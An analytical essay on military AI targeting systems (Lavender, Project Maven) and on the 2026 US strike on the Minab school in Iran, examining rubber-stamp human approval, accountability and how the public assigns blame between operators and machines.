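The best-known account of approval becoming a formality concerns Lavender, an AI program that the Israeli army used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the program in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Progressive Hub, which republished the article, his sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. At one stage the program had marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

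An extract in Longreads (2024) says that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One source said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was a man. They knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. A source quoted by Airwars said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

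Checking only that a target is male can catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who barely knows anyone in Hamas. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly listed, and most of the men among them would have passed the check. At 20 seconds per name, about five people could review the whole list in a 40-hour week. A proper review of ten minutes per name would take about 150 people in the same time.

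The army disputed this account, saying that the program's data was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender existed. Its reply does not directly contradict the sources, who also said that a person authorised each strike. The two sides disagree about how much that person did before approving it.

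Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. One newspaper article does not settle how long officers spent on each name. But if the footnote is right, humans still made the important choice, because senior commanders decided for thousands of people at once how sure the army had to be before it killed someone.

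That would also weaken an excuse Radeljić expects from governments, that civilian deaths were unintended computing errors, because the commanders would have accepted those errors in advance.

### Project Maven in Somalia

There is little evidence about what happens to civilians when an army adopts targeting software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept in November, looks at Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes there for years, so it could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

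| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from a higher death rate per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with numbers this small, chance alone could produce a gap that large about one time in four.

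Other changes came at about the same time as Maven. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

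According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), a task force operating under the new rules on 1 April 2018 watched live video of a pickup truck and logged every "adult male" who got in or out. It mistook Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, for a man and killed them both in a drone strike. The Pentagon's investigators found that the task force had followed standard procedures.

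The comparison therefore cannot show whether Maven caused the extra deaths. The software might have increased the harm, or it might have kept the looser rules from causing even more. Separating these effects would require comparing strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi's more careful conclusion is that there is no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm.

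One of Maven's purposes was to find more targets faster, so greater accuracy might not have lowered the total number of civilian deaths. Even if the software had cut deaths per strike by a third, 153 strikes would have killed about 40 civilians, compared with 25 before.

### More information but fewer independent checks

The military argues that this software lets people check more information than they could by hand. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war on Iran, said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "cut through the noise". According to Klare, commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems, which Maven combines into one. Combining them is an advantage because an officer in a hurry may open only two of the separate systems. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to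 protecting civilians.

Ignoring a machine can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues say the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner after rejecting the Aegis system's correct identification of it as civilian. Crootof gives the opposite account, so the case is weak evidence for either side. Still, a reviewer who distrusts an accurate system will make more mistakes than one who uses it well.

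Whether the software improves decisions depends on how an army uses the time saved. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to gather information on a target and 10 to check it, and software cuts the gathering to 5 minutes. The analyst could then spend 30 minutes checking each target and still handle twice as many as before, or keep the check at 10 minutes and handle nearly five times as many. Commanders in the middle of a war have obvious reasons to prefer the shorter check.

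Software can also flag something without explaining it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Shabibi reports, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The commander had a decision to make only because Maven had detected the vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

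When everything is on one screen, an officer may see a map label, a target file and a recommendation that all agree, and take them for three separate pieces of evidence. But if an analyst wrote the file from the map and the software based its recommendation on the file, all three come from the map.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and three people check each target in turn. If each check catches 70% of errors independently of the others, an average of six wrong targets remain after the first check, 1.8 after the second and 0.54 after the third. If all three people rely on the same faulty record, they may miss all 20. The middle row below assumes that half the errors come from a shared record.

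| Source of the 20 errors | Left after one check | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each check can catch them independently | 6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Half come from a shared faulty record | 13 | 10.9 | 10.3 |
| All come from a shared faulty record | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The three cases look the same on paper because every target has three signatures. In the middle case, a fourth reviewer using the same record would catch almost none of the remaining ten errors, while one person with a fresh photograph might catch most of them. The error behind the Minab strike may have been of this kind.

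Independent reviewers can reject valid targets, which helps to explain why armies skimp on independent checks. If each of the three reviewers also wrongly rejected 5% of valid targets, the army would lose about 140 of the 980. A commander would notice those lost targets sooner than 20 mistakes that nobody had caught.

### When approval is a real choice

Approval is a real decision when approvers could find out that a proposal is wrong and could act on it. They therefore need some evidence that neither the software nor the earlier reviewers relied on, such as recent video or a report from someone who knows the area. They also need enough time to use that evidence, so commanders must limit how many proposals each person reviews and not just urge them to be careful. Approvers must also be free to refuse or postpone a strike because they are unsure, without having to prove that the target is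 civilian.

The order in which the approver sees information may matter too. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think a case through before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. That task is very different from planning airstrikes, but testing the measures there would take few resources. Analysts could also maintain their skills by regularly building target files without the software.

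How often approvers reject proposals is a poor test of whether they are judging each one. Someone who accepts 98% of proposals may be approving them without checking, or may be reviewing a system that is right 98% of the time. A better test is to insert files with known errors into training exercises that look like ordinary work. If reviewers catch 70 of 100, their approval is a real check, but if they catch only five, the army can learn that the safeguard doesn't work before the failure kills anyone.

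The United States does not consistently ensure meaningful human oversight of targeting software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities? (2026)* finds that the Pentagon's main process for buying software has no fixed step to verify that such oversight is technically possible before development of a targeting system begins. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has cut key civilian protection staff and scrapped a database of records. After the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a military spokesperson told Airwars there was "no way of knowing" whether the strike had used AI. Without a record of which strikes used AI, the military cannot work out how often its officers catch the software's mistakes.

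## The strike on the school in Minab and who has answered for it

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders had reviewed the target. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the most detailed account of the error comes from officials who described the findings to Bloomberg in September. The New Indian Express and the Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarised Bloomberg's story.

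### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service, had labelled the building a military target, and Just Security traces the label to the years when the building belonged to the base. Walls later separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings. Satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost ten years.

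An American intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification remained. Accounts differ on what the analyst found. The New Indian Express mentions only changes at the site, while Avaz's *Problemi u Pentagonu*, a Bosnian newspaper report, says the analyst established that the building was an elementary school. Someone should have checked the building again if the analyst noted only new walls, and put it on the no-strike list if the analyst identified a school. Avaz adds that the targeting database dates from the 1980s and that the Pentagon has not finished introducing the program meant to unite its intelligence records.

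Talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault. Staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, and US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the school's coordinates from outdated data, according to a news report quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026).

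Palantir's Maven system combined the intelligence and helped planners rank the targets. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven also generated targets in this war, but no public account establishes that it proposed the school. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target. The Pentagon's investigators found that confidence in the site's military label stayed high throughout. The reviewers all appear to have wrongly assumed that the site was military, so their approvals were not independent checks.

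The imagery specialists' approval is the hardest to explain. Hindustan Times reported that dated imagery contributed to the error. But the changes had been visible for years, so the specialists either used very old images or had newer ones and did not check them for signs of a school.

CENTCOM also had a team to consider the risk to civilians, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reported in March that a US official blamed the cut on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's decision to scale back civilian protection. If the team had three 12-hour days to examine 1,000 targets, one person could have spent about two minutes on each, while ten people could have spent more than 20. Twenty minutes is long enough to notice a playground, but the reviewers would have needed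 to look at recent pictures and not just the file.

### The attack and the death toll

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran examined the strike in a report published on 17 September. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Two munitions hit the school, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved.

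YAC News describes the interval between the two reported strikes as brief, but a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* puts it at about 40 minutes. In 40 minutes, an officer watching the site might have seen children or parents outside and tried to stop the second strike. If the interval was only a minute or two, nobody could have learned of the mistake in time.

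The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact". That finding rules out a stray missile and the usual proportionality defence, which covers civilians killed in an attack on something else. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also treats the school as the direct target of a precision strike.

No independent body has made a final count of the dead. The UN mission puts the toll at at least 156, and Iranian state media reported 168. In March the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a lawyers' human rights group, said at least 175, while Fox News reported Iranian claims of up to 180. Iranian officials have put the number of children killed at 110 in one account and around 120 in another, and Bloomberg puts it at 123.

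Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, gave a breakdown of 156 deaths that Mehr, an Iranian news agency, reported: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic, and one teacher's unborn child. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News that every figure came from sources close to the Iranian government and that the graves in satellite images did not match the claimed toll. Her doubts about the exact number are reasonable, but the UN mission, which also accuses Iran of crimes against humanity, accepts that the strike killed more than 150 people.

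### Where the explanations conflict

In March, officials and former officials blamed people. One official told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was "colossal negligence". Wes Bryant, who had advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until the previous year, called it a failure of basic targeting standards. In September, Bloomberg's sources described many of the same human failures but added that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

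According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake. The UN mission blamed the United States as a whole for failing to verify the target.

| Account | Why US forces struck the school | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and a former adviser, March | Officers used outdated data to set the coordinates | People who failed to check the target |
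| Pentagon inquiry, as Bloomberg described it | An old military label survived every review | People at several stages, some of whom relied too much on Maven |
| Palantir | The company has not explained the strike but disclaims responsibility for the data | Not its software |
| UN mission | Intelligence suggested that a senior commander was there, and US forces did not verify it properly | The United States, which acted recklessly |

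Accounts conflict most over why US forces chose the building. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission says the United States acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's account, as relayed, mentions only the old label. Both could be true, for example if a report placed the commander at the base and the database still counted the school as part of it. The difference matters because officers would have a reason to hurry if the target was a commander who might leave at any moment, but a supposed naval building would still be there the next day. Publishing the target file could settle the question.

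Bloomberg's sources and the mission also disagree about what the attackers believed. The mission found that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". An officer who was highly confident that the building was military, as the Pentagon's investigators found, was not aware of such a risk. More senior leaders may have been. Leaders who want 1,000 targets approved in days, after nearly eliminating the staff who look for civilians, can expect some target files to be wrong. But a court could decide that knowing some target is probably a mistake is not enough to convict, and require knowledge that this building might be a school.

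The mission had little direct evidence of what American officers thought. Its chair, Sara Hossain, said in a statement published as UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that the mission had relied on 73 witnesses, satellite images, photographs, videos, expert information and 75 documents from the Iranian government. Those sources also covered Iran's repression of protesters, and the investigators could not enter the country. They could establish what the building was and what hit it, but they had to infer recklessness from how easy the school was to recognise.

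Lawyers have criticised the mission's reasoning, as in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. One difficulty is that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack, which usually means one not aimed at a specific military target, but also found that the missiles were aimed precisely at the school. The other obvious charge, wilfully attacking civilians, would raise the question of whether recklessness counts as intent, on which international courts differ. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as saying that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". That reasoning follows the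 Yugoslavia tribunal's approach and would probably fail at the International Criminal Court.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The case that the United States broke the law is stronger than the case that any individual committed a war crime, because the duty to take feasible precautions doesn't depend on a guilty mind. US forces attacked a clearly recognisable school, and one of their analysts had noticed changes at the site seven years earlier. Zand told Fox News that the school served the children of Guards' navy personnel and suggested that Iran was using the pupils as shields. Even if the pupils' parents were officers, that would not make the school a military objective, and the mission found no evidence of military use.

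### What Maven contributed

Palantir denies that finding bad data was Maven's job, while Bloomberg's sources say that some officers thought it was. These accounts can both be true. If they are, neither the software nor the people using it were checking the age of the intelligence, and each officer may have thought that this check had already happened. Responsibility for that misunderstanding depends on what users learned from the army's training and Palantir's documentation, which nobody has made public.

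After the strike, Palantir built tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This shows that the company thinks software can help with such checks, but not that the tools would have caught the error at Minab. They could have caught it by comparing the label with recent images, but they could have found the analyst's note only if Maven had access to the separate system that held it.

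Maven's speed may have mattered more than its lack of a warning. Without it, planners might have been limited to a few hundred targets on the first day, and a building inside an old base, with no known urgent purpose, might not have made the list. This is speculation, since the school's rank on the list is not public. It might have ranked near the top if the planners believed a commander was there. Officers have also bombed civilians on faulty intelligence without AI, so the error at Minab does not by itself show that the software made such errors more common.

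### What the United States has acknowledged

Hindustan Times reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. On 7 March President Trump told reporters that Iran had carried it out. He later called Tomahawks "very generic" and suggested that Iran or another country had fired the missile. Analysts told NPR that no Iranian missile resembled the one on video, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. By 11 March, according to NPR's headline, the Pentagon's own inquiry pointed to an American missile.

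Two days later, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said. In June Trump, citing an investigation, said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, denying intent without accepting responsibility.

Earlier US administrations admitted such attacks sooner. TRT Haber's *ABD, İran'da okulun vurulmasına yönelik sessizliğini koruyor*, a Turkish report published about two months after the strike, compares Minab with three cases. The United States acknowledged at once that it had bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad in 1991. It took five days to admit that its chain of command had decided on the Kunduz attack in 2015, and three weeks to apologise for the Kabul drone strike in 2021. Charles Blaha, a former State Department official, suggested that officials were reluctant this time to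 contradict Trump's claim about Iran.

Members of Congress have tried to get the findings released. When the Pentagon answered that it was still investigating, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called the answer inadequate and pathetic. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report a further demand on 13 July. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said the general had submitted a first version of the findings in April and CENTCOM had held it since.

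The Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to a CNN story summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An earlier episode may help explain why the Defense Intelligence Agency did not go ahead on its own. Egypt Independent reports that the agency once reviewed American strikes on nuclear sites without an express request from CENTCOM. The agency's analysis undermined Trump's description of their success, and its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job, which gives his successors an obvious reason to wait for a request.

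In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News relayed the story in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 17 November, Amann and Dannenbaum were still using the available evidence to assess whether the strike was lawful, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026). No published version of the report was known by early December.

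The US government rejected the UN report. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. As reported, neither response disputed the evidence about the school. The UN mission cannot bring criminal cases, but prosecutors elsewhere could use the evidence it collected.

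There is no public record that the United States has disciplined anyone for the strike or paid any of the families. In March, Human Rights Watch called for reparation and, where appropriate, prosecutions. In his articles of impeachment, Massie accuses Hegseth of systematically removing rules meant to limit civilian deaths, and says this led to the strike. Trump answered that Hegseth should be praised.

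The Minab strike has so far led to less accountability than the Kunduz strike, after which the military sanctioned 16 people and a president apologised. AI is a poor explanation for the difference, because the human reviewers at Minab could be identified and questioned. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but political leaders have withheld what the investigators learned.

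The known changes to targeting are mostly technical. Palantir's new checks may catch some outdated files, but there is no report that the Pentagon has rebuilt CENTCOM's civilian-harm team. That team was part of a wider programme to reduce civilian deaths across the armed forces. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon dissolved the programme and forced out Bryant, among others, as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. Commands that still wanted analysts for this work had to pay for them from their own budgets.

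### Whose choices led to the strike

People, not a machine, decided to attack the school. Those who approved the strike had the legal power to refuse or wait, but nothing they were shown seems to have given them a reason to do so. Approvers can correct an error only if they doubt the file, and each earlier signature made doubt seem less necessary.

Other people had more discretion, though none of them needed to know that the school existed to make their decisions. The administration decided that the first day of strikes would be overwhelming, and commanders chose more than 1,000 targets for it. If the building was on the list because of its old label, they could have delayed striking it for a week with little military disadvantage and used the time to check it. Pentagon leaders cut the civilian-harm team before the war, and others left a database from the 1980s in use while corrections accumulated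 elsewhere.

The attackers also chose the time, a Saturday morning, which is a school day in Iran. A strike at night would have destroyed the same building with few people inside, but officers who believed that it housed troops had no reason to consider this. One false label can therefore disable at once the check on the target, the estimate of civilian deaths and the choice of time.

Minab is therefore weak evidence that human approval keeps civilians safe, but it does not show that removing the human would have helped, because a fully autonomous system with the same database would have attacked the same building. A person with a recent photograph of the site, ten minutes to study it and permission to object might have stopped the strike.

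### Iran's response

Iran's government has treated the strike as deliberate. In early March Iranian officials asked the United States what threat the schoolchildren had posed, Global News reported. Askar Jalalian, a deputy justice minister, later called the attack deliberate and unjustifiable and said Iran had submitted documents to UN bodies, according to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*. Iran's media did not soften their language after Bloomberg found that errors and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Mehr repeated the details under a heading about a crime committed with artificial intelligence.

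These statements are poor evidence of what Iran's leaders privately believe, because they gain from accusing the United States of murder whether or not they think the strike was a mistake. They also had some grounds for suspicion. The UN mission concluded that another American strike killed 22 people at and around a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day, which CENTCOM denies. Two attacks on civilian sites within hours could be a policy or separate errors made in the same rush, and an enemy outside the American targeting system would struggle to tell which. The US government gave up its best means of showing that Minab was an accident when it blamed Iran and then withheld the inquiry.

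No available evidence shows that the school strike changed Iran's military conduct. Iran fired on targets across the region after the American and Israeli attacks began, but it had ample reason to do so even without the Minab strike, and no known order or statement links its choice of any target to the school. Iran's documented response has been to seek condemnation and legal action abroad, including at an urgent debate on the strike in the Human Rights Council on 27 March.

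## Whom people blame when a machine is involved

Many people blamed the Minab strike on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Memo Daily's *When The Machine Takes The Fall*, although the known failures were human. Blame matters because prosecutors, legislators and generals rarely pursue anyone without public pressure. If people blame the software, the officials who rushed the target list face less of that pressure. They may also escape it if people blame only the officer who approved the strike.

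### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had known for weeks about the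 clogged pipe that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's own automatic braking, which might have prevented the death, did not work while Uber's software was driving.

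Elish does not expect operators to take the blame after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the cause before the public heard about it. Operators are most likely to be blamed just after a well-publicised accident, if they seem to have been able to step in. Elish picked her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how common it is. The operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes and deserved some of the blame.

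### How blame moves as machines take over

Several experiments that vary the level of automation while keeping the harm the same find that people blame the person nearest to the harm less as the machine does more. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The more autonomous the system was, the less people blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. Autonomy had little effect on how reliable they thought the system was, but it reduced their interpersonal trust in it, the kind of trust people normally place in one another.

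When soldiers use autonomous robots, some of the blame for harm may shift from the soldiers to those who make the robots. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that participants blamed soldiers less for identical harm if the soldiers had handed their duties to autonomous robots. The less involved the soldiers were, or the less they knew about the robot's programming, the more participants blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. The pattern was the same whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed total of blame among them.

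Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested whether ordinary people see the responsibility gap that Sparrow describes. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of his story, in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the rest read that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. Everyone rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were on a scale from 1 to 7.

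The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Country | Human pilot held more responsible than AI pilot | General held more responsible when the pilot was an AI | Difference in the average for pilot and general |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 (not significant) |
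| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 | 0.33 (not significant) |
| All three | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 (not significant) |

Participants found the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI, and they assigned about as much responsibility overall. They gave the AI pilot a substantial share, with an average above the midpoint of the scale, although an AI cannot go to prison or pay compensation. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, but still less responsible than they held the human pilot. The philosopher John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no suitable person is available. These results suggest that he is right about the wish to punish, and that people may direct part of it at the machine.

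Describing a device differently can make people blame it more. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, described accidents in factories, hospitals and other places to two groups of about 145 people each. Calling the device an "autonomous robot" rather than a "machine" raised participants' blame of it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, though nothing else in the story changed. Participants seem to have thought the robot was more able to plan and control itself.

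In Dawtry and Callan's third study, 282 people read about a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. An officer ordered an operator to deploy an armed humanoid robot, which opened fire in confused circumstances and fatally wounded a teenage girl. Participants blamed a sophisticated robot more than a simpler one (3.53 against 2.95, d = 0.33), but they did not blame the humans reliably less. The officer's blame score was about 5.0 in both versions. The operator's was 4.7 with the sophisticated robot and 4.9 with the simpler one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

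This seems to conflict with Zwald and colleagues' finding that operators receive less blame as autonomy rises. One likely reason is that in both versions of the raid an officer gave the order and an operator sent in the robot, so the humans' role hardly changed. Greater autonomy may do little to reduce the blame people receive when they still visibly chose to use the machine.

In other circumstances, blaming the machine can help the humans. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants, of cases, some of them military, in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a rule, and were no more lenient to machines than to humans. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. An army that persuaded the public that its software had broken the rules might therefore protect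 its officers from blame.

The people making the decisions may also feel less responsible. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, participants deciding whether to attack rated their own responsibility lower when an AI advised them, and this held for both aggressive and cautious advice.

### Blame for holding fire

An operator can also face blame for not attacking. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, borrows a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike that would stop terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, but it might kill a child. In the first study, 720 people read that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. They rated how much blame the decision deserved, from 0 to 100.

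Participants blamed the human pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike (d = 0.28) and slightly less for launching it (d = 0.16). A second study of 549 people, which compared the pilot only with the AI, found a similar pattern. The effects are small, and participants did not seem to hold humans and machines to different standards. When asked beforehand what the pilot, drone or AI should do, about four in five people wanted the strike to go ahead in each case.

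Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains the difference. A pilot who launches is following an approved plan, which partly excuses him if the child dies, while a pilot who cancels is going against his superiors. People may not see a machine as part of the chain of command in the same way. In the third study, some participants read that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. They blamed him only 8.5 points more for cancelling than for launching, compared with over 20 points for an ordinary pilot, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

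The researchers excluded participants who rejected the idea that a machine could make moral decisions. In the first study, they excluded 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of the excluded participants had given the machine little or no blame. The results for the drone therefore describe only about half the people who read about it.

This finding is a problem for those who hope human discretion will restrain force. A pilot who chooses to spare a child may attract more blame than a machine that does the same, at least when the public expects a terrorist attack to follow. If the chain-of-command explanation is right, commanders could reduce that risk by stating before a mission that the pilot is free to refuse.

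### When the operator still takes the blame

The experiments on autonomy test whether people blame an operator less when a machine does more. They do not refute Elish, who claims that the operator gets more blame than his control over the events justifies. Suppose automation cuts an operator's control over a strike by 90%, and the public blames him 30% less. An experiment would correctly show that blame had fallen, but he would still get far more of it than his remaining control justified.

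The closest test of her idea comes from medicine. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments in which an AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. In the first, with 260 people, the nurse received about the same blame whether she had to authorise each of the system's decisions or only watched and could step in. Participants distinguished sharply only between a nurse with some power to intervene and one with none (d above 1.39). In the second, with 520 people, participants who read that the system was badly designed for human control blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, but did not blame the nurse less.

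If people judge soldiers the same way, automation's effect on blame will depend on whether a person still approves each attack. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may escape much of the blame for what it hits, while an officer who approves targets from a list may still receive nearly all of it, even if his commanders gave him 20 seconds per name and an outdated database. An army could then shield its software and senior officers from blame by keeping an approver who has no real chance to catch mistakes.

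In these experiments, a neutral narrator also tells participants at once who did what. After the accidents Elish describes, the first accounts came from plant managers and police, who had their own reasons to focus on the operator or had not yet examined the machine. People can also blame the machine at first, as they did with Claude over Minab.

### What shapes public support

Public acceptance of autonomous weapons seems to depend mainly on how many mistakes people expect the weapons to make. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp in a village with either a remotely controlled drone or an autonomous one. When respondents had no information about accuracy, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone.

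Telling people that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds that they would choose the autonomous one. When the autonomous drone was modestly safer, those odds were ten times higher still. These odds imply support of roughly 13% when the risks were equal and 60% when the autonomous drone was modestly safer. A much larger safety advantage had little further effect, so perhaps a third of participants would have rejected the autonomous drone even if it were far less likely to kill civilians.

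A separate survey of 300 people helps explain the low starting point. On average, respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remotely controlled one. But even people who thought the risks equal tended to prefer the drone with a human pilot, so fear of mistakes is only part of the explanation.

Worries about responsibility had no detectable effect on people's willingness to use the autonomous drone. Some participants read that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, but this did not make them more willing to use it. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. Promising accountability may do little to win public support, though a real promise might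 have more effect than one sentence in a survey.

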